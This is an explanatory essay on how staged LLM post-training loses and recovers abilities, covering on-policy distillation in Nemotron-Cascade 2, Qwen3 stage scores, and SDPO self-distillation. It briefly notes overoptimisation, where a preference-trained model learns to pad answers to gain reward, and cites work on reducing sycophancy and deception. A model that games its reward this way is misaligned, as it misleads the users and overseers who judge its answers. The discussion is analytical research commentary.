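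Mathematics and programming seem to conflict less than following strict rules and pleasing a judge. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and then on code alone. The code stage raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 44.4% to 51.8%. Its scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.9% on the 2024 problems and from 52.5% to 51.7% on the 2025 problems. The mathematics stage had already raised the coding score by 6.8 points. The two stages probably have more in common because both reward correct reasoning.

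Carefully ordering the training stages didn't prevent all the losses in Nemotron-Cascade 2. Some training with checkable rewards made the model's answers less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could lower its mathematics scores. The distillation stage was meant to restore lost abilities.

### How an earlier checkpoint teaches a later one

In on-policy distillation, the student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities on answers that the student has written itself. Yang and colleagues used three teachers, all descended from the same SFT model:

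| Prompts | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | The SFT model, before any reinforcement learning |
| Conversation | A copy of the SFT model that went straight to preference training in a separate run |
| Instructions, tools and science | A checkpoint from after the first two reinforcement learning stages |

The teachers and the student share an origin, so they divide text into the same tokens and their probabilities are easy to compare.

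For each prompt, the student writes an answer $y$. The teacher for that kind of prompt then reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The difference in log-probability is the training signal for the token:

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far. The signal is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and the update then makes the student more likely to write it. Training minimises

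$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t w_t\, a_t \log \pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

with $w_t$ and $a_t$ treated as constants. The weight $w_t$ corrects for a practical problem. Developers generate answers with fast software that gives slightly different probabilities from the software they train with. The weight is the student's probability in the training software divided by its probability in the fast software, and training ignores any token for which this ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.

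Suppose the student is halfway through a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning has made it hurry to a conclusion, while the SFT teacher is more inclined to check its work. With invented probabilities, four of the student's tokens might look like this:

| Token written | Student | Teacher | $a_t$ | Student in fast software | $w_t$ | Signal used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "check" | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
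| "the" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| "so" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | 0.40 | 1 | −1.39 |
| "twice" | 0.05 | 0.20 | +1.39 | 0.02 | ignored | 0 |

For "check", the signal is $\log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92$, and the weight of $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$ reduces it to 0.73. The update makes the student more likely to write "check" here and less likely to write "so". Once the student's probability for "check" reaches 0.50, the signal for that token is zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same signal, so it would discourage "check" if the final answer were wrong.

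Averaged over the tokens the student might write, $a_t$ is the negative KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This kind of distillation therefore amounts to training on a KL penalty without a reward, using a different reference model for each kind of prompt. The developer can pick the checkpoint that was best at each task as the reference. Like replay, distillation directly protects only the abilities that its prompts exercise.

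### What the distillation stage recovered

The clearest recovery was in mathematics. In an experiment with only mathematics prompts, the student began at 89.9% on AIME 2025, about two points below its SFT teacher, apparently because of earlier reinforcement learning. Distillation brought it level with the teacher, at 92.0%, within 30 updates, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. AIME has 30 problems, so the recovery amounts to less than one extra problem solved per attempt, though averaging over 64 attempts makes the figure steadier. The finished model scored 92.4%, so the later stages didn't undo the recovery.

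The gains in conversation were much larger. Yang and colleagues compared distillation with preference training from the same checkpoint, using the two parts of ArenaHard:

| Training | Updates | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

They present this as evidence of efficiency, and distillation did need far fewer updates. But the comparison leaves out the separate run of preference training that the conversation teacher had already been through. It's also unclear how much of the gain was recovery of lost ability. Instruction training may have lowered these scores, but the teacher had probably also gained abilities that the SFT model never had.

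The finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing. Distillation therefore supplied about four-fifths of the improvement from this point on, and the preference stage that followed lasted only about 30 updates. This suggests that a developer can instead pursue reward by training a separate copy hard on preferences, accepting that the copy will get worse at mathematics, and having the main model learn from it only on conversation prompts.

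However, that approach does not correct overoptimisation. If the copy has learned to pad its answers, the student will learn to pad too. NVIDIA's preference training adjusted the reward for length and gave a bonus to good short answers, which should reduce padding but not other such habits.

Yang and colleagues give before-and-after scores for mathematics and conversation, but not for the other abilities in the distillation stage. A rough check is to compare the finished model with Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model using a different recipe. Nemotron-Cascade 2 did better on every shared benchmark except function calling (52.9 against 53.8) and translation from English (84.1 against 86.2). None of the reinforcement learning stages targeted translation, and the distillation stage had no teacher for it. The two models also had different SFT data, so this comparison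 can't show that reinforcement learning caused the loss in translation, but it is the kind of loss this pipeline would be likely to miss.

Distillation might also repair a model after training has finished. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, use a checkpoint from before the damage as the teacher and report consistent recovery after forgetting and after compression. I wouldn't put much weight on this yet, because the paper is visibly unfinished and contradicts itself about whether its proposed explanation holds for forgetting.

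### Trade-offs other developers have accepted

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few that publish scores after each stage. The larger Qwen3 models first learn to reason from examples and then train on reasoning problems with GRPO. A third stage uses SFT to teach them to answer either with or without reasoning, which the team calls thinking mode fusion. The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covers more than 20 tasks, including instructions, tool use and human preferences. For the 32-billion-parameter model, answering with reasoning, the scores were:

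| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion (SFT) | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (conversation) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Tool use (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

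The Qwen team knowingly accepted lower scores in mathematics and coding in exchange for greater versatility. They suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model on the hardest problems. Given the size of the other gains, most developers would probably have made the same choice.

But most of the loss in mathematics came from the SFT stage, not from general reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME and 1.2 of the 2.7 points lost on LiveCodeBench, even though the team had tried to protect reasoning by drawing the reasoning examples from the model's own answers. When the model answered without reasoning, general reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 28.5% to 31.0% and left its coding score almost unchanged. Because general reinforcement learning mixed rewards from rules, reference answers and a learned reward model, these figures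 can't isolate the effect of preference training.

Another approach is to reject any training method that causes a measurable loss of ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce problems such as sycophancy and deception. An automatic check disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval fell entirely below the original model's interval. A rule like this can allow quite large losses. On a test of 500 questions with scores near 70%, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a drop of nearly 8 points could pass. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities that the three tests don't measure.

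For its smaller models, the Qwen team replaced most of the pipeline with distillation from larger ones. In one experiment, it took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers and trained it further on mathematics and code, with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
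| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | n/a |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, or one more problem, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. The teacher was a stronger model, so the student was gaining new abilities instead of recovering old ones. The experiment shows that distillation provides an efficient training signal, but it is limited evidence about forgetting.

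### When the model is its own teacher

A developer without a stronger teacher can use self-distillation instead. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* calls its version SDPO, short for self-distillation policy optimisation. The model writes a program, and the test software returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. SDPO adds this feedback to the prompt $x$, or a correct program if another attempt at the same problem succeeded. The same model then scores its original program again, one token at a time:

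$$a_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the program up to that token. If the message reports a division by zero, the tokens that led to it should become less likely, while the rest of the program receives little correction.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems and tested it on other abilities:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | SDPO |
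|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (trained task) | 27.9 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average of the four other tests | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO beat GRPO on every test, so it had the better balance of learning and forgetting. Most of its advantage came from learning more, since the difference in forgetting was only 0.6 points and both methods lost about a fifth of the creative writing score. The coding scores come from problems the model trained on, with half of the test cases visible during training, so they may overstate how much the model improved at programming in general.

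*Denser ≠ Better* tested SDPO over a longer sequence of stages, training on mathematics, science, tool use and then coding. SDPO learned quickly at first, scoring 56.4% on AIME after the mathematics stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the coding stage, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before the first stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

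The two papers' findings conflict less than these results suggest. In *Denser ≠ Better*, after training on coding alone, SDPO reached 60.1% on LiveCodeBench and GRPO reached 46.8%. SDPO also scored slightly higher on general knowledge (86.7% against 85.5%), but it lost more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. SDPO can therefore have the better balance of gains and losses after one task, but its losses become serious when it is trained on several tasks in sequence.

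Performance dropped mostly on tasks moderately similar to the training task. After mathematics training, SDPO's score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO's was 80.8%. Performance usually improved on both very similar and very different tasks. The researchers suggest that moderately similar tasks are close enough for the updates to affect them but not close enough to benefit. If that is right, a developer who tests only the trained skill and a few very different ones could miss the worst losses.

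Much of SDPO's fragility comes from its teacher. In some runs, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's after every update, so the student's mistakes passed into the teacher and then back to the student. Over the four tasks, a model trained this way collapsed in the third stage and its scores stayed near zero. In mathematics training, moving the teacher by an equivalent total amount but only once every ten updates raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%. Training the student to match the teacher's written reasoning as well as its final answer helped with short tool-use tasks but hurt mathematics and science, where the reasoning was long and often contained errors.

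The distillation stage in Nemotron-Cascade 2 avoids several of these problems. Its teachers don't change during training, they receive the same prompt as the student, and the stage lasts only about 50 updates. SDPO's collapse therefore gives reason for caution about using self-distillation to learn one new skill after another, but it is much weaker evidence against a short stage that restores old skills.

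SDPO also changes a model more than GRPO does in the same number of updates, and this larger change may cause some of its extra forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* tested this indirectly by merging the mathematics model with its starting weights. The best merge kept half of the change and only its 16 strongest directions in each weight matrix.

| Model | AIME | Logic puzzles | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 | 81.6 | 62.9 |
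| GRPO | 44.7 | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| SDPO | 56.4 | 74.5 | 58.7 |
| SDPO, merged | 50.2 | 79.4 | 61.6 |

The merged model kept most of the gain in mathematics and recovered most of the losses on the other two tests. It was still better than the GRPO model at mathematics, but slightly worse at logic and science. Merging after each of the four stages might stop the losses from building up, but these results cover only one stage.
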